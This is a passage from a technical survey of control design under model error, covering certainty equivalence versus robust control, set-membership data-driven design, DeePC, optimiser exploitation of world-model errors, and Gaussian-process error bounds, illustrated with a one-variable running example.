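The running example shows this with a cost that weights squared states and squared inputs equally. If the estimate of a is 0.2 too low, the certainty-equivalent controller's cost is about 7% higher than the best controller's. The difference falls to 1.6% if the estimate is 0.1 too low, and to 0.4% if it is 0.05 too low. With these weights, a designer who cares only about average cost has little reason to use robust control.

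Since the model error typically shrinks like 1/√N, the extra cost of certainty equivalence shrinks like 1/N. A hundred times as much data therefore reduces it a hundredfold, whereas Dean and colleagues' bound guarantees only a tenfold reduction for the robust controller. Lee and colleagues show that no fixed linear controller designed from recorded data can improve on the 1/N rate. For some classes of systems, certainty equivalence also matches their lower bound in how the extra cost grows with the number of states and inputs.

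Certainty equivalence, which treats the estimated model as exact, is guaranteed to work only when the model error is small enough. Mania and colleagues stress that the error must be much smaller than the robust method requires, and that robustness matters when uncertainty is moderate. How much smaller is hard to say from the theorems. In Fujinami and colleagues' one-variable case, a general theorem guarantees that certainty equivalence works for errors up to 2×10⁻¹³, but direct calculation shows that the controller tolerates an underestimate of about 0.034. A designer could not realistically meet the theorem's condition, but would have no guarantee without it.

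The robust theorem has a milder version of the same problem. It applies only if the model error times the loop's largest amplification is at most 1/5. In the three-state system, that means an error below about 0.006, several times smaller than the typical error after 60 runs. The stability guarantee does not depend on the cost theorem, so any robust controller the solver found in the experiment was still certain to stabilise the system if the error bound was correct.

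Later work has narrowed the gap between the two approaches. Fujinami and colleagues proved that a robust design can also reach the 1/N rate. Their bound has a larger constant than the bound for certainty equivalence, and they conjecture that this difference is real because a robust controller is designed for the worst error in any direction. They also studied *domain randomization*, a method from robotics that minimises the average cost over many models sampled around the estimate. With enough data, it should in theory perform as well as certainty equivalence.

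In tests on Dean and colleagues' three-state system, with 500 random repetitions, robust control and domain randomization both stabilized the system with fewer experiments than certainty equivalence needed. With more data, domain randomization improved faster than robust control and eventually matched certainty equivalence. On a simulated pendulum, domain randomization also beat certainty equivalence when there was little data.

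This makes domain randomization attractive, but so far only experiments show its advantage when data is limited. The proof requires more data for domain randomization than for certainty equivalence, and the algorithm in the experiments had no proof of convergence. *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (2026) gives an algorithm that keeps the loop stable for the sampled systems and lowers their average cost at every iteration, but leaves guarantees for finite data to future work.

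The case for certainty equivalence has also become stronger. *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR* (2026) extends the squared-error result to cost functions that put no weight on some directions. For controllers that keep learning while they run, Simchowitz and Foster proved in 2020 that certainty equivalence with added exploration is close to optimal. However, according to *Adapt and Stabilize, Then Learn and Optimize* (2025), existing methods of this kind need either a controller that already stabilises the system or an extremely accurate initial model.

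Certainty equivalence makes sense when the error is small compared with the stability margin, and robust design makes sense when data are scarce or the optimal controller works close to the edge of stability. A sensible compromise is to design the controller on the model, check it against the error bound, and move to a robust design only if it fails the check. These theorems cover average cost and stability, but not limits on the state. In the running example with a multiplier of 0.98, the average cost is finite, but the state can still leave the safe range. Robust predictive control handles such limits directly by planning with a margin for error.

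### Older results on fragile controllers

Control engineers had run into this problem decades earlier. In the 1970s they knew that the linear-quadratic regulator tolerates considerable model errors in continuous time if it can measure the whole state. For example, the loop stays stable even if the real actuator has only a little more than half the strength the model assumes. In many systems, the controller can't measure the whole state and has to estimate it from noisy sensors. The standard optimal design for this case, LQG, combines the regulator with a Kalman filter, which computes the best estimate of the state given the model.

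*Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) shows that this combination has no guaranteed tolerance for model error. The counterexample is a system with two states, one input and one sensor. Changing the noise level and the weights in the cost function can make the tolerated error in the actuator's strength arbitrarily small. For one choice of these numbers, an actuator just over 1% stronger than the model assumes makes the loop unstable.

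Mania and colleagues' squared-error theorem also covers LQG, and it is compatible with Doyle's example. The theorem guarantees that the extra cost is small when the model error is below a threshold that depends on the system, and Doyle's example shows that this threshold can be arbitrarily close to zero for some systems.

Learning during operation does not necessarily solve the problem. An *adaptive controller* adjusts its own gains as the machine runs, and by 1980 researchers had proved that several such controllers were stable. The proofs assumed that the designer knew certain facts about the system's structure, including an upper limit on its order, which is roughly the number of state variables needed to describe it. In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) simulated what happens when that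 limit is too low. They designed a controller for a first-order system, then ran it on a system that also had two fast, heavily damped modes.

With a constant target and a small sinusoidal disturbance in the measured output, the system appeared to settle, but one of the controller's gains kept drifting until the loop became unstable. The rule that adjusts the gain adds up the product of the tracking error and the measured output over time. The disturbance is present in both, so their product does not average to zero and the gain keeps changing. A weaker disturbance only delays the instability, which takes about four times as long to develop when the disturbance is halved. The constant target made this worse because it excites the system too little to determine both of the controller's gains.

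Rohrs and colleagues concluded that engineers could not use the adaptive algorithms of the time with confidence, but that no longer holds for the field as a whole. A 2021 timeline from the IEEE Control Systems Society shows a series of later modifications, followed by wide use in industry. One remedy is to keep the gains within preset limits. *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, by Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, uses a version of this remedy to prove robustness to unmodelled dynamics for linear systems whose state the controller can measure.

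### Why optimisation seeks out model error

Doyle's controller was optimal for its model, and so was the one that failed in the three-state experiment. Optimisation makes model error more dangerous because it selects the option with the lowest predicted cost, and that prediction can be low either because the option is good or because the model underestimates its cost.

When a planner picks the plan with the lowest predicted loss, that prediction tends to be too low, even if the model's predictions are right on average. Suppose the planner compares 100 plans that all have a true loss of 10, and the prediction errors are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The lowest prediction will be about 7.5, which is 2.5 below the true loss. This bias grows with the number of plans compared, from about 0.85 with three plans to 3.9 with 10,000.

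*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in decision analysis, where it leads to disappointment with the chosen project. Its Bayesian remedy is to adjust each estimate toward the value expected beforehand. A planner that used the prior information that all plans cost about 10 would treat the low estimate of 7.5 as luck and correct it to about 10.

Searching is still worthwhile when the plans' true costs differ. If the true costs in the example also vary around 10 with a standard deviation of 1, the chosen plan has a predicted cost of about 6.5 and a true cost of about 8.2. This plan is better than average, but only half of the predicted reduction is real. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper confirms the general pattern that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart.

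A planner allowed to use any plan whose *predicted* distance from a wall is large enough will tend to select plans for which the model overestimates that distance. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, similarly notes that a plan that meets a limit on safety costs in the model may still exceed it in reality.

Learned models can perform worse than a calculation that assumes uniform error would suggest, because their errors are larger in some regions than in others. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) describes how an optimiser often proposes action sequences that take the model into regions with little or no training data, where its errors are large, because nothing keeps the search near the recorded data. A longer search can then produce a plan that works less well in reality than one from a shorter search.

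*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) measured this in simulation using *world models*, here neural networks that predict how a scene will develop in a compressed representation of camera images. In one task, the planner had to steer through a door between two rooms. In each iteration, it sampled 300 action sequences, kept the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, and concentrated the next round of samples around them. The researchers executed the current plan after every iteration, which planners normally don't do.

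The success rate rose to 56% after 11 iterations, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The predicted cost fell throughout the standard 30-iteration search, so a designer who looked only at the model would have thought the plan was still improving. In seven of 13 combinations of model, task and planner, the final plans failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, they failed on at most 8% of those problems.

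The obvious safeguards did not work well. The predicted cost was almost useless for telling failing plans from successful ones, and so was the distance between the predicted final state and the training data. Restricting actions to the range in the training data helped in the door task, but had no effect on the share of lost problems in a task where a robot arm moves a cube. In the cube task, the individual actions were mostly ordinary, but the model mispredicted their combined effect.

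Tian and colleagues found that a different check did help. They trained a small network to infer the actions from consecutive predicted states, and penalised plans whose actions did not match the inferred ones. Success in the door task rose from 39% to 76% without a change to the world model. The errors in that task came partly from position labels that disagreed with the images, and a model retrained on corrected labels reached 82%. Most of these figures come from executing a single plan without feedback. Replanning during execution lets the controller correct some mistakes, but even then the check raised success in the cube task from 70% to 81%.

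In one comparison, stronger optimisation did not lead to more exploitation of the model's errors. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared the predicted and actual returns of each executed plan. All the planners overestimated the return, by about 2 units at the shortest planning horizon and about 2.5 at the longest, but a planner that combined gradients with sampling did no worse than one that used sampling alone. The paper attributes the overestimation mainly to the model's estimate of long-term value, which is optimistic by design, so changing the optimiser would not remove it.

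*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks two controllers in the opposite order to their true performance. In the running example with â = 1.0 and heavily penalized inputs, the model ranks u = −0.1x above u = −0.5x, although u = −0.1x makes the true system unstable. The paper proves that, for systems with finitely many states and actions and a rich enough set of possible controllers, such a pair exists unless the model ranks all controllers correctly or all controllers perform equally well in either the model or the true system.

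The theorem proves that a misranked pair exists, but not that an optimiser will find it or that the loss will be large. The paper therefore also considers a weaker requirement that allows small misrankings, and derives a planning horizon within which the model is guaranteed to meet it.

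## Which systems are consistent with the data, and can one controller be safe for all of them?

A designer can keep every model that could have produced the recorded data, rather than a single fitted model, and look for one controller that works for all of them. Control engineers call this the *set-membership* approach. It requires only a limit on the size of the noise, not its probability distribution. Zheng, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Data-Driven Safe Control using Density Functions*, call these models the *consistency set*.

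Suppose three trials of the running example start at x = 0.5, without input, and end at 0.66, 0.56 and 0.53. If the noise never exceeds 0.1, the first trial puts 0.5a between 0.56 and 0.76, so a lies between 1.12 and 1.52. The second trial gives a range of 0.92 to 1.32, and the third 0.86 to 1.26. Only the values from 1.12 to 1.26 are consistent with all three trials, and the true value of 1.2 is among them.

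A controller u = −kx keeps |x| ≤ 1 if |a − k| is at most 0.9, because the noise can add another 0.1. For this to hold for every a from 1.12 to 1.26, k must lie between 0.36 and 2.02. So one controller, such as u = −0.7x, can be safe for the whole set. A designer who wants small inputs would choose k = 0.36, but could use 0.3 if they knew a exactly.

Each new trial can only remove values from the set, and the set can shrink quickly. If the noise is spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, the interval is on average 0.8/(N+1) wide after N trials, or about 0.008 after 100. The 95% Hoeffding bound for 100 trials gives an interval about 0.11 wide. But the set shrinks this fast only if the noise sometimes comes close to its assumed limit. If the noise never exceeds 0.05 and the designer assumes 0.1, the interval stays at least 0.2 wide however many trials there are.

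### When the noise limit is wrong

Assuming too small a noise limit is more dangerous. With a limit of 0.05, the first trial requires a to be at least 1.22 and the third requires it to be at most 1.16. No value of a satisfies both, so at least one of the noise limit and the form of the model is wrong. If the true rule had a cubic term, for example, trials from different starting points could rule out every value of a even with a correct noise limit.

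With an assumed noise limit of 0.066, the values consistent with the data run from 1.188 to 1.192. This set is not empty and looks precise, but it excludes the true value because the noise in the third trial was −0.07. A designer who believed the limit would accept any multiplier up to 0.934 and might choose u = −0.258x. On the true system the multiplier is 0.942 and the noise can reach 0.1, so a state of 1 can move to 1.042. Repeated noise of that size would push the state towards 1.72.

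The smallest noise limit that leaves any value consistent with the data is 0.065, half the gap between the highest and lowest outcomes. The recording is compatible with every larger limit. Further trials may raise the minimum above 0.065 and so rule out more limits, but they can't confirm any limit, because the next disturbance could exceed it. The limit has to come from another source, such as the physics of the machine, with a margin added. A very narrow set of consistent values isn't good evidence of an accurate model, since it may only mean that the assumed limit is close to the minimum.

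Sensor noise needs its own limit. If each reading in the example can also be wrong by up to 0.05, the three trials are consistent with any value of a between 0.93 and 1.51, a range about four times as wide as before. This wider range avoids the bias that sensor noise causes in least squares, provided that both limits are correct. Many methods that design a controller directly from data do not handle sensor noise. According to *Direct Data Driven Control Using Noisy Measurements* (2025), much of that work assumes high-quality measurements of the full state.

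### Many states and the matrix S-lemma

For a system with several states, the designer collects the recorded steps as columns of matrices. X₋ holds the states, U₋ the inputs, X₊ the next states and W₋ the unknown noise, so that

X₊ = A·X₋ + B·U₋ + W₋.

Van Waarde, Camlibel and Mesbahi (2020), in *From noisy data to feedback controllers*, assume a quadratic limit on the noise. In its simplest form this is W₋W₋ᵀ ≤ Φ for a known matrix Φ, where the inequality means that Φ − W₋W₋ᵀ has no negative eigenvalues. It limits the total energy of the noise over the whole recording, in every direction. Substituting for W₋ gives

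(X₊ − A·X₋ − B·U₋)(X₊ − A·X₋ − B·U₋)ᵀ ≤ Φ,

and the pairs (A, B) that satisfy this are exactly the systems consistent with the data.

A limit on each noise value implies a limit on the total energy, but using only the energy limit loses some information. In the running example, the squared noise values can add up to at most 3 × 0.1² = 0.03. The three trials are then consistent with any value of a between 1.00 and 1.33, a range more than twice as wide as the exact one. More trials would barely narrow this range, which settles at about 0.16 on either side of the true value when the noise is evenly spread.

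The designer now wants one feedback rule u = Kx that stabilises every consistent system. A sufficient condition is that some positive definite matrix P satisfies

P − (A + BK)·P·(A + BK)ᵀ > 0

for all of them. Such a P provides a way of measuring the size of the state that makes it shrink at every step without noise. The difficulty is that the condition has to hold for infinitely many pairs (A, B).

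Both inequalities are quadratic in A and B, so the question is whether one quadratic inequality implies another. The *S-lemma*, a classical result by Yakubovich, answers this for ordinary vectors. In the running example, let d be the difference between a and the least-squares estimate, 1.167. The energy limit becomes

g(d) = 0.0207 − 0.75d² ≥ 0,

and the controller u = −1.167x stabilises the system if

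f(d) = 1 − d² > 0.

Subtracting twice the first function from the second gives f − 2g, which is about 0.959 + 0.5d² and so is positive for every d. Therefore f is positive wherever g is at least zero, and the single number 2, called a *multiplier*, replaces a check of every value of a. The S-lemma also gives the converse, that a suitable multiplier exists if the implication is true and g is positive somewhere.

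Van Waarde and his co-authors extended the lemma to matrices. After a change of variables, the search for P, K and the multiplier becomes a *linear matrix inequality*, a kind of convex problem that standard software can solve. Under a mild condition that the designer can check from the data, the test is exact, so if the solver finds no solution, no K works for all the consistent systems with a single P. The paper leaves open whether some K could still work with different P for different systems.

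Data are *informative* for a task if one controller achieves the task for every consistent system, which can happen even when A and B remain very uncertain. In one of the paper's examples, the true system is x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t), and the data consist of three recorded steps with a total noise energy of at most 1. If the unknown system is written as x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b·u(t) + w(t), the data allow values of a from about −0.16 to 3.16 and values of b from 0 to 2. The controller u = −1.5x stabilises every consistent pair (a, b), because a − 1.5b never exceeds about 0.71 in size. An older method the paper tests on the same data finds no controller.

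More noise makes it harder to find a controller that works for the whole set. In simulations of an unstable system with three states, van Waarde and colleagues generated 100 data sets of 20 steps for each noise level. When the noise vector had a length of at most 0.71, they found a stabilising controller from all 100 data sets. The number fell to 82 at a length of 1.41 and to 73 at 1.55. The inputs had a standard deviation of 1, so these are high noise levels.

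They also designed controllers for a simulated fighter aircraft with six states, using 750 samples. They scored each controller by how strongly noise disturbs one chosen state. The best possible score with exact knowledge of the system was 1.000. The data-driven controllers scored 1.007 with a noise standard deviation of 0.005, 1.146 with 0.05 and 3.579 with 0.5. With a standard deviation of 1, the solver found no controller.

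The score depended on the assumed noise limit as well as the actual noise. At a standard deviation of 0.5, lowering the limit on noise energy by about 10% improved the score from 3.579 to 2.706. The researchers could verify that the lower limit was correct because they had generated the noise. An engineer with a real recording can't do this, and would be tempted by the better score to assume too little noise.

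### From stability to safety

Zheng and colleagues note that earlier set-membership methods could guarantee stability and worst-case performance, but could not guarantee that the state avoids an arbitrary unsafe region. Their method covers systems whose dynamics are polynomials with unknown coefficients. Each noisy sample gives linear inequalities on the coefficients, and the method searches for a controller together with a function that proves safety for every system consistent with the data. The proof covers both noise in the recorded data and bounded disturbances while the controller runs.

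Another way to represent the set is a *matrix zonotope*, which consists of all matrices of the form

C + β₁G₁ + β₂G₂ + … + βₘGₘ,

where C is a central model, the G's are fixed matrices and each β can take any value between −1 and 1. With one unknown number, this is just an interval. Oumer, Alanwar and Zamani (2025), in *Data-Driven Safety Verification using Barrier Certificates and Matrix Zonotopes*, compute the zonotope by subtracting every permitted noise record from the data and applying the least-squares formula to each result. If the noise limit is correct, the true system is certain to be in the set.

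The calculation is simple, but the resulting set is larger than necessary because the calculation allows for noise records that aren't consistent with any single system. In the running example, it gives 1.167 ± 0.2, or 0.97 to 1.37, compared with 1.12 to 1.26 for the exact set. The ± 0.2 also stays the same no matter how many trials start from x = 0.5.

To prove safety, Oumer and colleagues look for a *barrier certificate*, a function of the state that is negative wherever the system may start, is positive wherever it is unsafe, and never increases from one step to the next. If these conditions hold for every model in the set, every permitted input and all permitted noise, no trajectory can get from a starting state to an unsafe one.

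Their first version of the search treats every entry of A and B as an extra variable. For two states and one input, this gives 11 variables, and the search found a certificate. For five states it would give 41, too many for the computer they used. Their second version keeps only the central model and treats the spread of the other models as an additional disturbance. This reduces the five-state problem to 11 variables, and they report a certificate for it too.

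The five-state result is doubtful, however. The disturbance can reach 2.17 in every state, in a region only 3 to 6 units wide. If the paper's numbers are right, it can carry the central model from a starting state into the unsafe region in a single step, so no barrier certificate can exist. Either one of the printed numbers is wrong or the solver accepted a function that does not quite satisfy the conditions. The example also shows how much precision is lost when model error is treated as a free disturbance, which in this case has a size that does not depend on the state.

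### Does skipping the model remove the error?

Willems' fundamental lemma, which uses the recording in place of a model, seems to offer a way around all this. In its exact form, it cuts the recording into overlapping windows of L steps and places them side by side as columns of two matrices, H(u) for the inputs and H(y) for the outputs. A pair of sequences ū and ȳ of the same length is then a possible trajectory of the system if and only if some set of weights α satisfies

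H(u)·α = ū and H(y)·α = ȳ.

Apart from its assumptions about the system, the lemma requires the recorded input to be *persistently exciting* of order L + n, where n is the number of states. This means that the matrix whose columns are all the windows of L + n consecutive inputs has linearly independent rows.

Two recorded steps of the running example show how this works without noise. Suppose x = 0.5 with no input led to 0.6, and x = 0.6 with u = −0.5 led to 0.22. To predict the next state from x = 1 with u = −0.7, we weight the first step by 0.32 and the second by 1.4, so that the weighted states add up to 1 and the weighted inputs to −0.7. The weighted next states then add up to 0.5, which is also what the true rule gives (1.2 − 0.7).

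*Data-enabled predictive control*, or DeePC, uses the lemma to plan. At each time step it looks for weights that reproduce the last few measured inputs and outputs, which fixes the current state. The same weights predict future inputs and outputs, and an optimiser chooses the prediction that best meets the control objective while staying within the limits. The controller applies the first planned input and repeats the process at the next step. *Fast-DeePC* (2026) notes that this is provably equivalent to predictive control with an exact model when the data are noise-free and sufficiently exciting.

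Noise breaks this equivalence, and *DUST* (Pilipovsky and Tsiotras, 2024) points out that direct methods based on the lemma then degrade quickly. The three trials that ended at 0.66, 0.56 and 0.53 show why. Any weights that add up to 1 reproduce the starting state of 0.5. Equal weights predict a next state of 0.583, close to the true average of 0.6. But weights of −4.08, 0 and 5.08 predict a next state of almost zero. A planner that penalises large states will choose weights like these, because it optimises the weights too. It will then predict that the unstable system returns to its target without any control.

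One of the two parts of the usual repair is *regularisation*, which adds a penalty on large weights to the cost. If the planner in the example minimises the squared prediction plus λ times the sum of the squared weights, it predicts 0.30 for λ = 0.01, 0.53 for λ = 0.1 and 0.58 for λ = 1. As λ grows, the prediction approaches 0.583, which is what a least-squares model with a = 1.167 gives, so enough regularisation leads back to the fitted model that the method was supposed to avoid.

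The second part is a *slack variable*. Noise may make the latest measurements inconsistent with every combination of recorded windows, and then the planning problem has no solution. The slack variable lets the predictions differ slightly from the measurements, with a penalty on the difference.

Neither repair is a guarantee by itself, because the size of the penalties is a tuning choice and does not bound the remaining error. A proof again needs a limit on the noise. For example, Li, Shi and Shi (2026) prove in *DeoPC* that a related controller stays stable with bounded noise, and that if it can find a plan at the start, it can find one at every later step. The result also requires persistently exciting data and conditions on the starting point. They tested the controller in simulations of an unstable chemical reactor.

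Schoellig and colleagues tested DeePC on a simulated car that has to reach a goal and can measure only its position. On flat terrain the system is linear, and the theory requires 51 recorded samples. With far fewer, the planning problem had no solution. With 51, the controller behaved just like one using the exact model, and more data brought no improvement. On bumpy terrain with measurement noise, the controller needed more data to stabilise the car, and some error remained. After suitable tuning, it came close to a model-based controller that wrongly assumed flat terrain. So although DeePC uses no explicit model, it still had error from assuming a linear system.

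### What noise costs in safety and performance

*Near-Optimal Design of Safe Output Feedback Controllers from Noisy Data* (Furieri, Guo and colleagues, 2021) studies how much model error a controller can tolerate before it becomes unsafe, and how much performance it gives up. The systems are linear and run for a fixed number of steps, with bounded noise and hard limits on the inputs and outputs. The controller receives only noisy output measurements. The method first estimates how the outputs respond to the inputs, using any identification technique, and then designs a controller that keeps inputs and outputs within their limits for every system within a given distance of the estimate.

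They prove that if this distance is small enough, the controller is safe on the true system and its extra cost grows roughly in proportion to the distance. By contrast, in problems without limits, the extra cost of certainty equivalence grows with the square of the model error when that error is small. A linear rate is plausible with limits because the controller must keep a margin proportional to the error. In the running example, suppose the designer knows a to within ε and wants the smallest safe inputs. The gain k must suit the largest possible a, so it may be up to 2ε larger than necessary.

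DeePC plans a fixed sequence of inputs and relies on replanning to correct mistakes, while Furieri and colleagues plan a feedback rule that will react to later measurements. This greatly affects what one can prove in advance. In the running example, no fixed sequence of inputs can rule out noise carrying the state past the limit in seven steps, even if the designer knows a exactly, whereas the feedback rule u = −0.7x guarantees |x| ≤ 1 forever. However, planning a feedback rule requires solving a larger optimisation problem.

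### Direct and indirect design under noise

The most detailed recent comparison of direct and indirect methods under noise is by Vuille and colleagues, who tried to certify the stability of a simulated network with five states that switches between three unknown linear rules. Their direct method searches for a measure of the state's size that shrinks along the recorded steps, then uses statistical theory to bound how often that measure could fail to shrink on unseen steps. Their indirect method fits the three rules to half of the data and counts how often the predictions miss by more than a chosen amount on the other half. It uses this count to bound the prediction error and then the growth rate of the true system.

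With normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.001, the indirect method certified stability with 95% confidence after about 800 samples. The direct method needed about 2,200, and its computing time grew much faster with the amount of data.

The difference was larger when one sample in 250 on average had noise with a standard deviation of 1. The indirect method still certified stability, but the direct method never produced a useful bound. The direct method requires the measure of size to behave well on every recorded step, so a few bad samples can ruin the result. The indirect method discarded the worst-fitting 5% of samples in each round of fitting. Much of its advantage here may come from this step, since the tested version of the direct method could not discard samples. Vuille and colleagues suggest adding this ability in future work.

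They also improved the direct method for bounded noise. In a test with noise vectors of length up to 0.1, an older bound never certified stability because it includes a worst-case noise term that does not shrink with more data. Their new bound, which avoids this term, certified stability after about 7,500 samples.

*Data-Driven Density Steering via the Gromov-Wasserstein Optimal Transport Distance* (2025) compares the cost and safety of direct and indirect controllers in simulations where the state had to stay within a limit with a stated probability. On average over ten trials, the indirect controller had the highest cost but kept the state within the limit. The direct controller overfitted the noisy data and violated the limit, and the violations became worse as the noise increased.

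## How does a Gaussian process show where it is ignorant, and how far can it be trusted?

The set-membership methods above require the engineer to choose a form for the model, such as a straight line or a polynomial, and their guarantees fail if the form is wrong. *Gaussian process regression* starts from a weaker assumption, that nearby inputs have similar outputs. For every state it gives a prediction and a standard deviation, which is small near the recorded data and grows away from them. This is useful for safety because the designer needs to know where the model error could be large. But the standard deviation gives an error bound only under further assumptions, and the usual proof requires a number that engineers don't know how to obtain for a real machine.

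### Predicting from nearby data

In the running example without input, the next state is f(x) + w with f(x) = 1.2x. Suppose the designer does not know that f is a straight line. They choose a *kernel*, a function k(x, x′) that sets how closely the values of f at two points should be related. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel,

k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/(2ℓ²)),

which is 1 when the points coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The *length scale* ℓ sets how quickly. With ℓ = 0.5, the kernel is 0.88 at a distance of 0.25, 0.61 at 0.5 and 0.14 at 1.

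A *Gaussian process* is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of points follow a joint normal distribution. The kernel supplies the covariances. With a prior mean of zero, every value of f starts out as 0 with a standard deviation of 1. After N measurements y₁, …, y_N at the points x₁, …, x_N, with noise of variance λ, the rules for conditioning a normal distribution give a new mean and variance at every x:

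μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y,

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹k(x).

Here K holds the kernel values between all pairs of recorded points, and k(x) holds those between x and each recorded point.

With one measurement, each matrix is a single number. Suppose a trial from x = 0.5 ends at 0.66 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, so λ = 0.01. Then μ(x) = 0.66·k/1.01 and σ²(x) = 1 − k²/1.01, where k is the kernel value between x and 0.5.

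| State x | True f(x) | Prediction μ(x) | Standard deviation σ(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| −0.5 | −0.60 | 0.09 | 0.99 |

Away from the data, the prediction returns toward the prior mean of zero. A controller that used only μ would predict that a state of 1 falls to 0.40 without control, when it actually grows to 1.2. Only the standard deviation of 0.80 indicates that the prediction is unreliable, and here it is about as large as the error.

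A second trial, from x = 0, that ends at 0.05 reduces the standard deviation at x = 0.25 from 0.48 to 0.19. At x = 1 it only falls from 0.80 to 0.74. More trials from the same places would not help much either. Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2021), in *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, show that if n recorded points lie within a distance ρ of x, then

σ²(x) ≤ k(0) − k(ρ)²/(k(0) + λ/n),

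for kernels that depend only on distance and decrease with it. If all the trials start at 0.5, the bound is exact at x = 1, and the standard deviation there stays above 0.79 even after a million trials.

The formula for σ² does not contain the measured outcomes y. If the trial from x = 0 had ended at 5 instead of 0.05, the standard deviation at 0.25 would still be 0.19, as long as the designer kept the same kernel and noise level. With both fixed, σ depends on where the data are, but not on whether they fit the assumed kernel.

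### Stronger assumptions and the terrain example

*Bayesian linear regression* makes a stronger assumption. The designer fixes a list of features and puts a normal prior on their coefficients, and the data then update that prior. With the single feature x and a prior standard deviation of 1 for a, the trial from 0.5 gives a = 1.27 with a standard deviation of 0.20. The prediction at x = 1 is therefore 1.27 ± 0.20, much better than the Gaussian process's 0.40 ± 0.80. This model is itself a Gaussian process with the kernel x·x′, under which the values of f at distant points are as closely related as those at nearby ones. It also takes less computation. The computing time grows in proportion to the number of data points, whereas for a general Gaussian process it typically grows with the cube.

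The extra precision of Bayesian linear regression is justified only if its features are right. Suppose the true rule is 1.2x + 0.4x³, as in the earlier example of a model that is too simple. After 100 trials from x = 0.5 with an average outcome of 0.65, Bayesian linear regression predicts 1.30 ± 0.02 at x = 1, but the true value is 1.6. The Gaussian process predicts 0.39 ± 0.80, which is further from the true value, but the error is only 1.5 of its standard deviations, compared with 15 for the linear regression.

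Schoellig and colleagues illustrate the same trade-off with a car that learns the height of the terrain under it. The true height at position p is 0.01·cos(18p), and the measurements are noisy and leave out one stretch of road. Bayesian linear regression with periodic features of exactly the right form predicted the missing hills well, with a narrow uncertainty band. A Gaussian process does not need those features. They chose the kernel settings that made the recorded data most probable, and the uncertainty band widened across the gap, as it should. With the wrong features or kernel settings, both methods gave biased predictions and uncertainty bands that were too narrow.

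An example with two measurements shows how this happens. The hills repeat every 0.35 units of distance. Suppose the car has measured the height at two neighbouring peaks, both 0.01, with negligible noise, and the prior standard deviation is also 0.01. Halfway between the peaks, the true height is −0.01. With a length scale of 0.1, the Gaussian process predicts 0.0044 ± 0.0095 there, which is wrong, but the true height is only about 1.5 standard deviations away. With a length scale of 1, it predicts 0.0101 ± 0.0002, and the true height is more than 90 standard deviations away. The two measurements are also consistent with flat ground, so the designer cannot tell from them that the length scale is too long.

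### From a standard deviation to an error bound

Even with the right prior, σ alone does not give a safety bound. At any single state, the true value lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the prediction with 95% probability, but a safety proof has to cover every state the system might visit. As with a per-step safety guarantee, the chance of at least one failure grows with the number of predictions. An optimiser also tends to choose states where the model is too optimistic. If the controller keeps learning, the bound must still hold after each new measurement.

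The 95% also depends on the prior, because it is an average over functions drawn from the prior, whereas a machine has one fixed f. If functions like that f are very rare under the prior, as the hilly road is with a length scale of 1, we can't infer anything useful about this machine from the 95%.

The usual remedy treats f as fixed and widens the band by a factor β:

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ β·σ(x) for all x, with probability at least 1−δ, where

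β = B + (R/√λ)·√(ln det(I + K/λ) + 2·ln(1/δ)).

The probability now refers only to the noise in the recordings. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) derives this form from results in Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori's doctoral thesis. It holds after every measurement at once, even if earlier outcomes determined where later measurements were taken. Older versions contain the maximum information gain, which is hard to compute. The determinant replaces it and can be calculated from the recorded points.

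R measures how widely the noise scatters. For normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, R is 0.1, and the same value works for any zero-mean noise that never exceeds 0.1 in size. B is an upper limit on the *norm* of f, a measure of the function's size and roughness that depends on the kernel. With the squared exponential kernel and ℓ = 0.5, a function that swings from 1 to −1 over a distance of 1 has a norm of at least 1.5. The same swing over a distance of 0.1 requires a norm of at least 10.

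For the kernel x·x′, the norm of a·x is |a|, so a designer who is sure that a lies between −2 and 2 can set B = 2. After one trial from x = 0.5 with δ = 0.05, β is 5.0 and the error bound at x = 1 is 0.99. After 100 trials, β rises to 5.7 but σ shrinks to 0.02, so the bound is 0.11. That is about twice the Hoeffding bound of 0.054 for the same trials, but the Hoeffding bound holds only if the number of trials is fixed in advance.

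With the squared exponential kernel, the running example has no valid B. No straight line except zero has a finite norm under this kernel, so the theorem does not cover f(x) = 1.2x. Some functions very close to the line do have finite norms, but a designer who used one would have to add its gap from the line to the error bound. Fiedler and colleagues warn that there can also be no valid B when the type of kernel is right and only its settings are wrong. The theorem also assumes the kernel was fixed in advance, so it does not cover the common practice of tuning the length scale on the same data.

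### A bound from a prior and a limit on the slope

Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2019), in *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control*, do not need the norm of f. They assume that f is a random draw from the Gaussian process, that the noise is normally distributed, and that f has a known *Lipschitz constant* L, meaning that its values at any two points differ by at most L times the distance between them.

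The proof covers the relevant region with a grid. At each grid point the error follows a normal distribution, which bounds the chance that the error exceeds a given multiple of σ. Requiring these chances to sum to at most δ over all M grid points gives a multiplier of √(2·ln(M/δ)). Between grid points, the Lipschitz constant and the smoothness of μ and σ limit how much larger the error can be, which adds a small term to the bound.

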